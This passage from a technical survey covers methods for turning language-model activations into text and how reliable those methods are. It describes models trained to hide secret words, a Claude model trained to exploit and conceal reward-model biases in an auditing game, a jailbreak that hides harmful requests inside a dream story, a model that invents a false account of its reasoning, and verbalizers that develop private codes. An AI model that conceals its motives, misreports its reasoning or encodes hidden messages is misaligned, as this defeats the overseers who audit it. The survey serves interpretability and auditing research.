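These results are impressive because the oracle was not trained on activations from models with such additional training, and the secrets never appeared in readable form in the prompt. But on one of the three tasks, the oracle did worse than a simple trick that uses no activations, which is to start a new user message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish the sentence.

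Another test addresses text inversion, in which a decoder recovers the prompt from the activations and answers from that. The researchers trained models on the biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave them only a name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food and sport. The prompt did not contain the answers, so recovering it could not help. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The models themselves answered such questions with over 80% accuracy. However, the models did little better than chance when the same questions were put in yes-or-no form, so the facts may not have been firmly present in the activations.

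Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that LatentQA's questions often ask for details that a decoder cannot easily get from the activations, which teaches it to guess or be vague. They wrote new questions by splitting a model's chain of thought in two. The decoder receives activations from the first part and answers a question about the second. They chose questions whose answers are not revealed by the text of the first part. This change alone raised the decoder's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Together with other changes, such as reading five layers at once, it raised the score to 0.435, though they describe the gains in capability as marginal.

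An oracle's results also depend on how the investigator uses it. Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it read only the last activation and 2.10 when it read the last 50, which was better than giving the model itself the full text and asking it. On a yes-or-no question about flattery, the oracle nearly always answered "no", so its accuracy was 50%. But the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.83, so much of the failure came from the cutoff between the two answers, as with the deception probes.

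An oracle normally answers even when the activation contains little relevant information. One remedy is to ask repeatedly and keep only the answers that are consistent. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this level of agreement occurred in less than a fifth of cases. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence. Having the oracle score each word on a list of candidates gave the highest accuracy and the most informative confidence. This works well for a game with a known vocabulary, but it requires the investigator to fix the possible answers in advance, as a probe does.

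Oracles are still developing quickly. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an oracle for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B that receives activations from every layer of the model, each inserted at the corresponding layer of the oracle. In some training examples, the oracle has to give the next step in the model's chain of thought.

### Predictive Concept Decoders: a short list of concepts

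It is hard to check how an oracle arrived at its answer. Predictive Concept Decoders make this easier by forcing all the information through a short list that a person can inspect. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built one for Llama-3.1-8B. An encoder computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the constants $b$ turn an activation $a$ of 4,096 numbers into scores for 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the resulting scores back into a list of 4,096 numbers, which goes into a copy of Llama along with a question. The choice of 16 concepts can carry at most about 196 bits, although their scores can carry additional information. The encoder does not receive the question, so the list cannot be fitted to a particular answer.

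Training had two stages. First, Llama read 32 tokens of web text, the encoder compressed its activations at the last 16, and the decoder used the result to predict the next 16 tokens. This stage needed no labels. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married. They labeled these examples by asking Llama several related questions and keeping only conversations in which its answers were consistent. They trained on 78 attributes and tested on two others, age and gender. With enough web text, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA decoder without the bottleneck.

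Huang and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could reveal things that Llama did not report when asked. They gave Llama the answer to a question about a large prime number as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoders mentioned the shortcut far more often, but removing the bottleneck after training worked best. In another test, prompts tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions. When the trick hid the request in a story about a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful topic 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. For a more complicated trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate. The short list therefore leaves out some information in the activations.

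The list is most useful when the decoder makes a surprising claim. Llama usually explains its refusals of harmful requests by citing the user's safety, but the decoder attributed them to legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 refusals, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts and responsibility. This is weaker support than it seems, because the description also mentions full stops, and a concept that responds to full stops could be active almost anywhere.

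A second example is more convincing. When Llama wrongly judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.9, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error, so the mistake did depend on information about dates.

### Natural language autoencoders: rebuilding the activation

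All these training methods need some text or answer to serve as a target, and for a private chain of thought there may be none. A natural language autoencoder avoids the problem by using the activation itself as the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the network. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$, and the reconstructor reads only $z$ and tries to rebuild $h$. Training minimises the average squared error:

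$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_h\,\mathbb E_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\left[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstruction score compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

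Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read many texts and list the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. This training typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. It also taught the verbalizer Claude's guesses about what a network represents, which may influence the later descriptions.

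The main training uses no further summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer's output is separate words, so the researchers cannot adjust it by tracing the error back through the text, and they use reinforcement learning instead. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructor turns each into an activation. If the errors are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the last description more likely and the first less likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned at the start. For three Claude models, the final reconstruction scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

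The objective does not require the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs without the initial training, the text became garbled even as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the finished autoencoders relied on a hidden code. Reordering the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

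They also tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what an activation should contain. Results improved with training in all five, though sometimes only a little. On one set of classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model with access to the original text would do well on all these tests, so the tests are more useful for tracking progress than for showing that the method is needed.

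Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a stronger test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore made information in the text easier for Qwen to use. The advantage depends on the reader, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

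A better reconstruction score does not guarantee a more useful description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, just as a catalogue number can identify a book without describing its contents. Experiments partly support this. Chalnev independently developed a similar decoder, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the decoder's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Bazzani and Mossing found that later in training, descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how Qwen solved mathematics problems, while reconstruction continued to improve.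 Readable descriptions and accurate reconstruction evidently go together early in training, but the objective rewards only reconstruction.

### The auditing game

A verbalizer raised an auditor's success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15% in a game where the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The target's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, the auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the target associated its odd habits with known biases of reward models, not just list the habits.

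In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it and applied the verbalizer to the reply. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the motive behind it. The verbalizer helped the auditor connect the habits, but not find significantly more of them.

The game shows that an investigator can sometimes find a motive without seeing the data that caused it or knowing what to ask. But the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, so the result does not show that the method would work reliably on a new model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also chose a layer just before the middle of the network, guided by earlier research that had located a feature for reward-model bias there in the same kind of model. Verbalizers for a later layer mentioned individual biases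 but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have this guidance.

It is also unclear how much of the motive came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned from the documents about the Oxford study. An activation may have triggered recall of those documents without containing the motive itself. This matters little to an auditor who only wants a lead, but for anyone who wants to know what a state contains, a useful control would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5. The invented documents also stated the motive in words, and a motive that emerged without such text might be harder to describe.

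Auditors who could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the invented study almost immediately, so the verbalizer gave them no benefit. It did help auditors who could search all the training data, because they tended to look in the later stages, where the study did not appear.

Planted motives may also be easier to find than the causes of ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from realistic conversations and tested their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. They then gave an agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools tested,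 which were Activation Oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, improved the agent's predictions.

This held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The descriptions usually included both the detail that the edit changed and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly identified the detail as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The agent was already a strong language model with access to the full conversation, which left less for a decoder to add. Still, describing what a state contains often doesn't explain what the model does.

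### Supervision, questions and cost

| Method | What training requires | What the user can ask | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes and SelfIE | Nothing | Anything, but with unreliable answers | No training |
| Activation Oracles | Questions with known answers, and ordinary text | Any question the user thinks of | 10 processor-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, 90 for one with 70 billion |
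| Predictive Concept Decoders | Ordinary text, then questions about users | Any question, with a list of concepts for checking the answer | Training on 72 million tokens of text, plus descriptions of 32,768 concepts |
| Natural language autoencoders | Summaries by another model, then only activations | Nothing specific, since the verbalizer chooses what to describe | About 576 processor-hours of reinforcement learning for a model with 27 billion parameters, then about 500 tokens per activation |

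A natural language autoencoder is most useful when the investigator doesn't know what to ask. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions of the activations mentioned the other language well before the model used it, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. With an oracle, they would have needed to think to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, and the question might have suggested the answer. An oracle is more convenient once the investigator has such a hypothesis.

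Combining the two approaches has so far brought little benefit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their verbalizers to answer questions. The resulting oracles did better than oracles trained without any preparation, but preparing a model by training it to reproduce the text before an activation often worked about as well and took less compute.

The amount of computation these decoders need limits where people can use them. At 500 tokens per activation, describing a line of twenty tokens at a single layer takes about 10,000 tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described the average. This made it easier to notice that Qwen had invented information, since the signs were present throughout the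 invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because the clearest evidence was at a single position.

An investigator may be able to reuse a decoder after small changes to the network. Karvonen and colleagues applied their oracles, without retraining them, to models that had received additional training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders lose little of their reconstruction score on lightly retrained versions of the original model. Both results concern close variants of the decoder's original network, a much easier case than an unrelated network with its own code.

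## Tests of whether verbal decoders report what is there

A verbal decoder that correctly answers a question about an activation may have read the answer there, recovered the prompt and worked out the answer itself, or guessed. Its fluency doesn't help to tell these cases apart, because the decoder is a language model and writes fluently regardless of its input. In a useful test, these three routes would lead to different answers.

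### Answers that need no activation

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) begins with a test that earlier researchers had used to show that verbal decoders work. A model processes a text that mentions, for example, a country, and the decoder uses the model's activations to answer a question about it, such as what its currency is. Li and colleagues added a baseline, a copy of the model that received the text and the question but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline and a LatentQA decoder both answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, while Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

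They also tested whether text inversion could explain the decoders' success. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This procedure also averaged 64%, although it did worse than the LatentQA decoder on questions about athletes. This test therefore cannot rule out that LatentQA decoders work by inversion, though the result doesn't prove that they do.

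A stricter test needs answers that are missing from the prompt and unknown to the decoder. Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of fictional people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, so a decoder could guess them from stereotypes, and the LatentQA decoder for Llama named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, the decoder was right 3% of the time, and its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned. When both the names and the attributes were invented words, LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on every question.

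The researchers then trained the decoder, but not the model it was reading, on the invented facts. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, since the model had no information about these people. The LatentQA decoder was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes was right 24% to 50% of the time. Lucky guesses may account for part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers. But correct answers that come from guessing or from the decoder's own memory are not evidence of what information the model contains.

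These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and decoders with fairly narrow training. Karvonen and colleagues' Activation Oracles, which had broader training, did better than untrained copies on a similar test. So verbalizers can occasionally report knowledge that is neither in the prompt nor in their own weights.

Bauer and colleagues recommend building this check into every evaluation of an oracle. A good task should be solvable from the activations but hard for someone who reads only the text, and the experimenter should test the second condition directly. They add that an oracle that never beat a text reader could still show whether a particular activation contains certain information, but it would be no better than the text reader for monitoring.

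In another response, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) made the inversion explicit by training a decoder to rebuild the source text from an activation. A separate, frozen model then answered questions about the rebuilt text, which an investigator can read to see where an answer came from. These decoders did better than verbalizers that answer questions directly, mainly because they were trained to favor better reconstructions over worse ones. The approach suits questions about the input, but it is less obvious how it could reveal a plan or motive that the source text does not mention.

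### Invented details

Natural language autoencoders receive no question, so they have no cue for a plausible answer. Their output still includes invented details, such as the white jacket in the description of the carrot couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these inventions by running the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and using a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract and check each claim about the text.

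False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant throughout training, but they were rarely far-fetched. For a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder generated the claim that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source on the subject that the text did not mention. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable than those that appeared only once.

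In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. For example, one source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description included "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two surnames seem to keep some of the sound of the correct one.

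The same descriptions were informative in other ways. A model that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained three new autoencoders, unsupported claims became more frequent as reconstruction improved, whereas the rate stayed flat for the Claude models. Differences in the models and judges may explain this.

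The figure of 76% to 93% overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation. The prompt for the carrot couplet never mentions a rabbit, so a correct report that the model is about to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether the source text supports a claim, not whether the claim accurately describes the model's computation. Invented names and quotations are errors by either standard.

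Anthropic notes that investigators can easily catch invented details about the input by checking the text, but that the same problem could affect claims about a model's reasoning, which are much harder to check. Its researchers therefore rely on themes and independent evidence.

In one investigation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 do a sum with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's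 answer.

Activation Oracles' answers are harder to interpret in this way. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded a question without changing its meaning, their oracles' scores changed by up to ten percentage points. The oracles also gave confident, made-up explanations. Because these explanations fit the question, they are harder to spot than made-up claims in an unprompted description.

### Flipping one claim at a time

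An autoencoder comes with a reconstruction score, and it would be convenient if a high score meant that a description was true. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this claim by claim on the released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. The study's reconstruction score is

$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the one rebuilt from the description, and the cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The constant $c_0$ is the average cosine for descriptions paired with the wrong activations. A score of 0 is therefore no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

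The audit takes a description $z$, changes a single claim $c$ to a false alternative, and computes the score again. The drop is

$$\Delta(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

where $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with the changed claim. If the drop exceeds a chosen threshold, the claim is grounded. Suppose a description names a Korean king and has a score of 0.84. If the score is still 0.83 after the auditor substitutes another king, the reconstruction hardly depends on which king it was.

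A language model wrote the edits. With one editor, only 68% of the edits changed a single claim and nothing else. The rest also changed the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. Dingeto switched to an editor that made valid edits 99% of the time.

The autoencoder's average score was 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10, so the choice of threshold makes little difference. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of the score, while hiding its content words preserved only 4%. The reconstructor evidently relies on a description's overall meaning and very little on any one detail.

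Dingeto describes the 2% as a lower bound because reconstruction is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation did encode a topic, a reconstruction-based test recovered it only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, but the two procedures differ enough that this is only a rough guide. Descriptions also tend to repeat themselves, so editing one mention of a rabbit may have little effect if the word appears four more times.

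Dingeto trained linear probes to read the gist of a text and its specific facts from the activations. After correction for guessing, the probes recovered about 18% of the gist from a single position, but only 6% of the specifics. Averaging activations over a text raised the figure for gist to about 50%. Dingeto concludes that most of the details are missing from the activation, so the verbal decoder has to make them up.

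The details should still be in the activation in some form, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that an activation normally determines the whole prompt. The probes show that the details are not easy to extract at that layer, so "missing" is too strong if it means that no reader could recover them. Some become easier to extract at later layers. For claims that the verbalizer got wrong, the model's own output layer ranked the true word among its top 50 0.6% of the time at the layer the autoencoder reads, and 10.1% of the time at layer 27.

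*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a related test of whole descriptions, in which the true description of an activation got a better reconstruction score than a description of another activation in all 320 comparisons. When the competing description differed from the true one by a single false claim, the true one scored better in only 60% of 35 comparisons, which could be chance given the standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The reconstruction score is therefore good evidence that a description belongs to a particular activation, but poor evidence that any one sentence in it is true.

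### Private codes

A false claim can also be grounded. Dingeto trained small language models on stories that each had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, and then trained autoencoders on the models' activations. A computer filled in the stories from a template, so Dingeto knew exactly what each activation could contain. The autoencoders read activations from after the object but before the activity, so any claim about the activity or the ending had to be a guess.

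In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer's description placed her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94. Changing "market" to another place lowered the score by 0.10, and changing "mirror" to another object lowered it by 0.11. Changing her name, which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01. The verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed a private code in which the false words carried information about the activation.

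Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. In the affected parts of the stories, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. The share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

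Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran paraphrasing and translation tests on larger autoencoders and found little sign of hidden codes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar result for a released decoder. But these tests would detect only codes that depend on exact wording. If "market" signals a forest, a faithful French translation will still mention a market, and a reconstructor that understands French can still use the code. Replacing the reconstructor is a better test for codes like this. Codes may also be less likely in the larger autoencoders, because these start from readable summaries and have far more to describe than five items. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough training would produce hidden codes.

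### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto first tried to fix these problems by changing the autoencoder. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims raised the reward but did not improve the audit results, because the verbalizer learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that scored well. Training the model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions was worse, because it erased details that a probe could previously read.

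The remedy that worked was to train the model being read. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to one of the model's layers. Each has to predict a chosen piece of content, such as the place in the story, and the model trains on the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+w\,\mathcal L_{\text{content}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, and the second is the predictors' loss, weighted by $w$. Training therefore favors keeping the chosen content in a form that a linear reader can use.

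With the artificial stories, this worked almost perfectly. New probes, trained separately from the predictors, read the chosen content with 100% accuracy, and new verbalizers reported it correctly. Private codes disappeared in all five runs. The autoencoder now placed Mia in the forest with a compass, though it still invented an ending. The text loss rose by 0.001 nats, which means the model gave the correct next word about 0.1% less probability on average.

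Dingeto then applied the method to Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, and chose 64 words whose presence in the recent text should stay readable. Probes detected their presence with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in an otherwise identical model. The loss rose by 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct next word by 13% to 18%.

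The verbalizer benefited much less than the probes. When it stated that one of the 64 words was present, it was right 44% of the time, up from 6% without the remedy. A probe that found the same share of the words was right about 80% of the time. Larger reconstructors and a direct reward for truth did not close this gap. Private codes may also have persisted, since the share of grounded claims still exceeded the share of true ones by 33 percentage points, down from 42.

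Dingeto therefore recommends using the probe to check the verbalizer. In one test, an adversary replaced a true word in a description with the false one that lowered the reconstruction score least. The score fell about 87% less than it would have with a random false word. The probe still detected the false claims with an AUROC of 0.95 in the model trained with RECAP, but did no better than chance in the ordinary model.

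This result is promising for content chosen in advance, but for words outside the chosen set, probes did no better than in the ordinary model. Most of the readability also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, although using them on every tenth step preserved much of it. Readable content may also have nothing to do with the model's behaviour, which hardly changed when Dingeto transplanted activations at the layer in question.

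### Whether an oracle knows when it is right

A decoder that is often wrong can still be useful if its confidence shows which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues tested this with four oracles on the secret-word game. Each oracle read 20 models, each with a different secret word. The word never appears in the text, so text inversion cannot produce it, and an oracle without activations could be right at most one time in twenty. They compared five measures of confidence, using 6,000 trials per measure for each oracle. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between an oracle's confidence and its accuracy. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

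| Measure of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among twenty sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" for confidence | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Confidence that the oracle states as a number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

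The oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether their answers were correct. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. In two trials with a model hiding the word "blue", an oracle stated 100% confidence both times, although only one answer was correct. Measuring confidence by agreement among twenty samples instead gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

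For free-text answers, agreement among twenty sampled answers is the most dependable measure across the four oracles. How well agreement matches accuracy depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, but five secret words with known answers are enough to set the temperature. With more labelled examples, the probability of the written answer works about as well after rescaling and requires only one answer.

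Scoring a list of candidate words, instead of taking the oracle's free-text answer, more than doubled the accuracy of two of the oracles. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers were blank or generic words such as "secret", "password" or "yes", rather than other candidates. On the trials with these wrong answers, scoring the list found the right word in a third to a half of cases. The oracle had extracted information about the word, but generic answers were more probable as text. Without a list of candidates, an auditor can only start with the answers that the oracle repeats most often.

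### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model under investigation can make the oracle worse at finding what that model is hiding. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on the activations of different copies.

The effect was clearest for models that gave hints about their hidden word and were trained only on this game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same hidden word named it only 35% of the time. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a model hiding one of these words tended to miss that word and find the other. All the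 oracles did worse on models that refused to discuss their hidden word, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

The information did reach the oracle, since probes could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations shortly before it answered. Bersia and Gaintseva then removed the changes that training had made to the oracle, a few layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 did most to restore the missing word. The oracle had therefore learned a way of answering that left the word out.

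It is less clear why the oracle learned this. It may have learned to ignore the word because a trace of it was present in every training example, whatever the question, and so never helped the oracle choose between answers. If this is right, the blind spot would be most likely for a persistent motive, which is what auditors most want to find. But the experiments cover only one base model and five words, and the verbalizer in the auditing game did sometimes reveal a motive even though it had started as a copy of the target.

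### What better training can fix

Blind spots and poor calibration look fixable. The oracle trained on the original Qwen model had no comparable blind spot, and an auditor can compare several oracles trained differently. Scoring candidates improved existing oracles without retraining. Better questions, of the kind Bauer and colleagues recommend, can also keep an oracle from being rewarded for answers it could get from the text.

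Fabrications by natural language autoencoders are harder to eliminate because the training objective permits them. Training rewards the verbalizer for any text that helps the reconstructor. A false claim is not penalized if the reconstructor ignores it, and it is rewarded if the verbalizer and reconstructor have made it part of a code. Šekrst and Geld compare this with a model's written chain of thought and with people's reports about their own minds. In each case, words that reliably accompany a process can still misdescribe it. Longer training on the same objective gives no reason to expect more truthful descriptions, and in experiments by Lek and colleagues it made the descriptions less truthful.

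Changing the objective can help. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The description therefore doesn't improve the best reconstruction, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

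Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" in the description shows that it came from "right", and the verbalizer is rewarded for including it. Compared with their own autoencoders trained in the usual way, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for a Qwen model, from 78% to 61% for a Gemma model and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, another open model. The descriptions remained about as useful for predicting the text and the model's behaviour.

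That is a real improvement, but most of the claims still lack support in the text, and the new objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true either. Lek and colleagues considered checking claims against the source text during training, which would penalise invented quotations directly. They warn that it would also push the descriptions away from information that only the activation can provide. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes rewarding the verbalizer when its description supports a true account more than a similar false one. This is practical for claims about the input, which anyone can check. Applying it to claims about a plan or a motive would require already knowing which account is true, which is what the decoder is supposed to find out.

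## Experiments across networks: shared decoders and messages between models

A decoder trained on one network usually fails on another, because even networks that behave identically can use different codes. If training leads different networks to arrange their states in similar ways, though, a translator could convert one code into another and let the decoder be reused. Researchers have built such translators for several kinds of network, and one decoder now answers questions about models from four families. But supporting each new network still takes some additional training, and the tests mostly cover text the model has just been given.

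### Comparing states by their relations

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the objects we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

The hypothesis cannot be about the numbers themselves, since rotating a network's residual stream changes the numbers but not the behaviour. It is about relations between states, for example that the state for "rabbit" is closer to the one for "hare" than to the one for "tax". Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, turned such relations into a common code. They choose some reference inputs, called anchors, and replace each state with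 a list of its similarities to the anchors:

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(e_x,e_{a_1}),\;\cos(e_x,e_{a_2}),\;\dots,\;\cos(e_x,e_{a_m})\big)$$

Here $e_x$ is the network's state for the input $x$, and $e_{a_j}$ is its state for anchor $j$. The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose one network represents "rabbit" as (1, 0) and the anchors "hare" and "tax" as (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The relative representation of "rabbit" is then (0.8, 0). A second network uses the same code rotated by 90 degrees, so "rabbit" is (0, 1), "hare" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "tax" is (−1, 0). All three vectors differ from those in the first network, but the relative representation of "rabbit" is still (0.8, 0).

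Moschella and colleagues tested this on about 20,000 English words from FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different data. Before conversion, the two vectors for the same word were unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.01. After conversion with 300 random anchors, the average was 0.86, and the closest match for a word in the other set was usually the word itself. The finer structure agreed less well, with only about half of a word's ten nearest neighbours the same in both sets on average.

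With a common code, a researcher can train a classifier on one network's states and apply it to another's without further training. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) does this with anchors that are learned mixtures of examples instead of random anchors. It tests the classifier on a network that was not used to learn the mixtures.

This method is the closest to a universal decoder in this line of research, but it needs paired examples, though not labels, because both networks must process the same anchors. It is also invariant only to rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale, while most of the re-encodings that an attention head's values allow also change the angles between states.

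### Translation without paired examples

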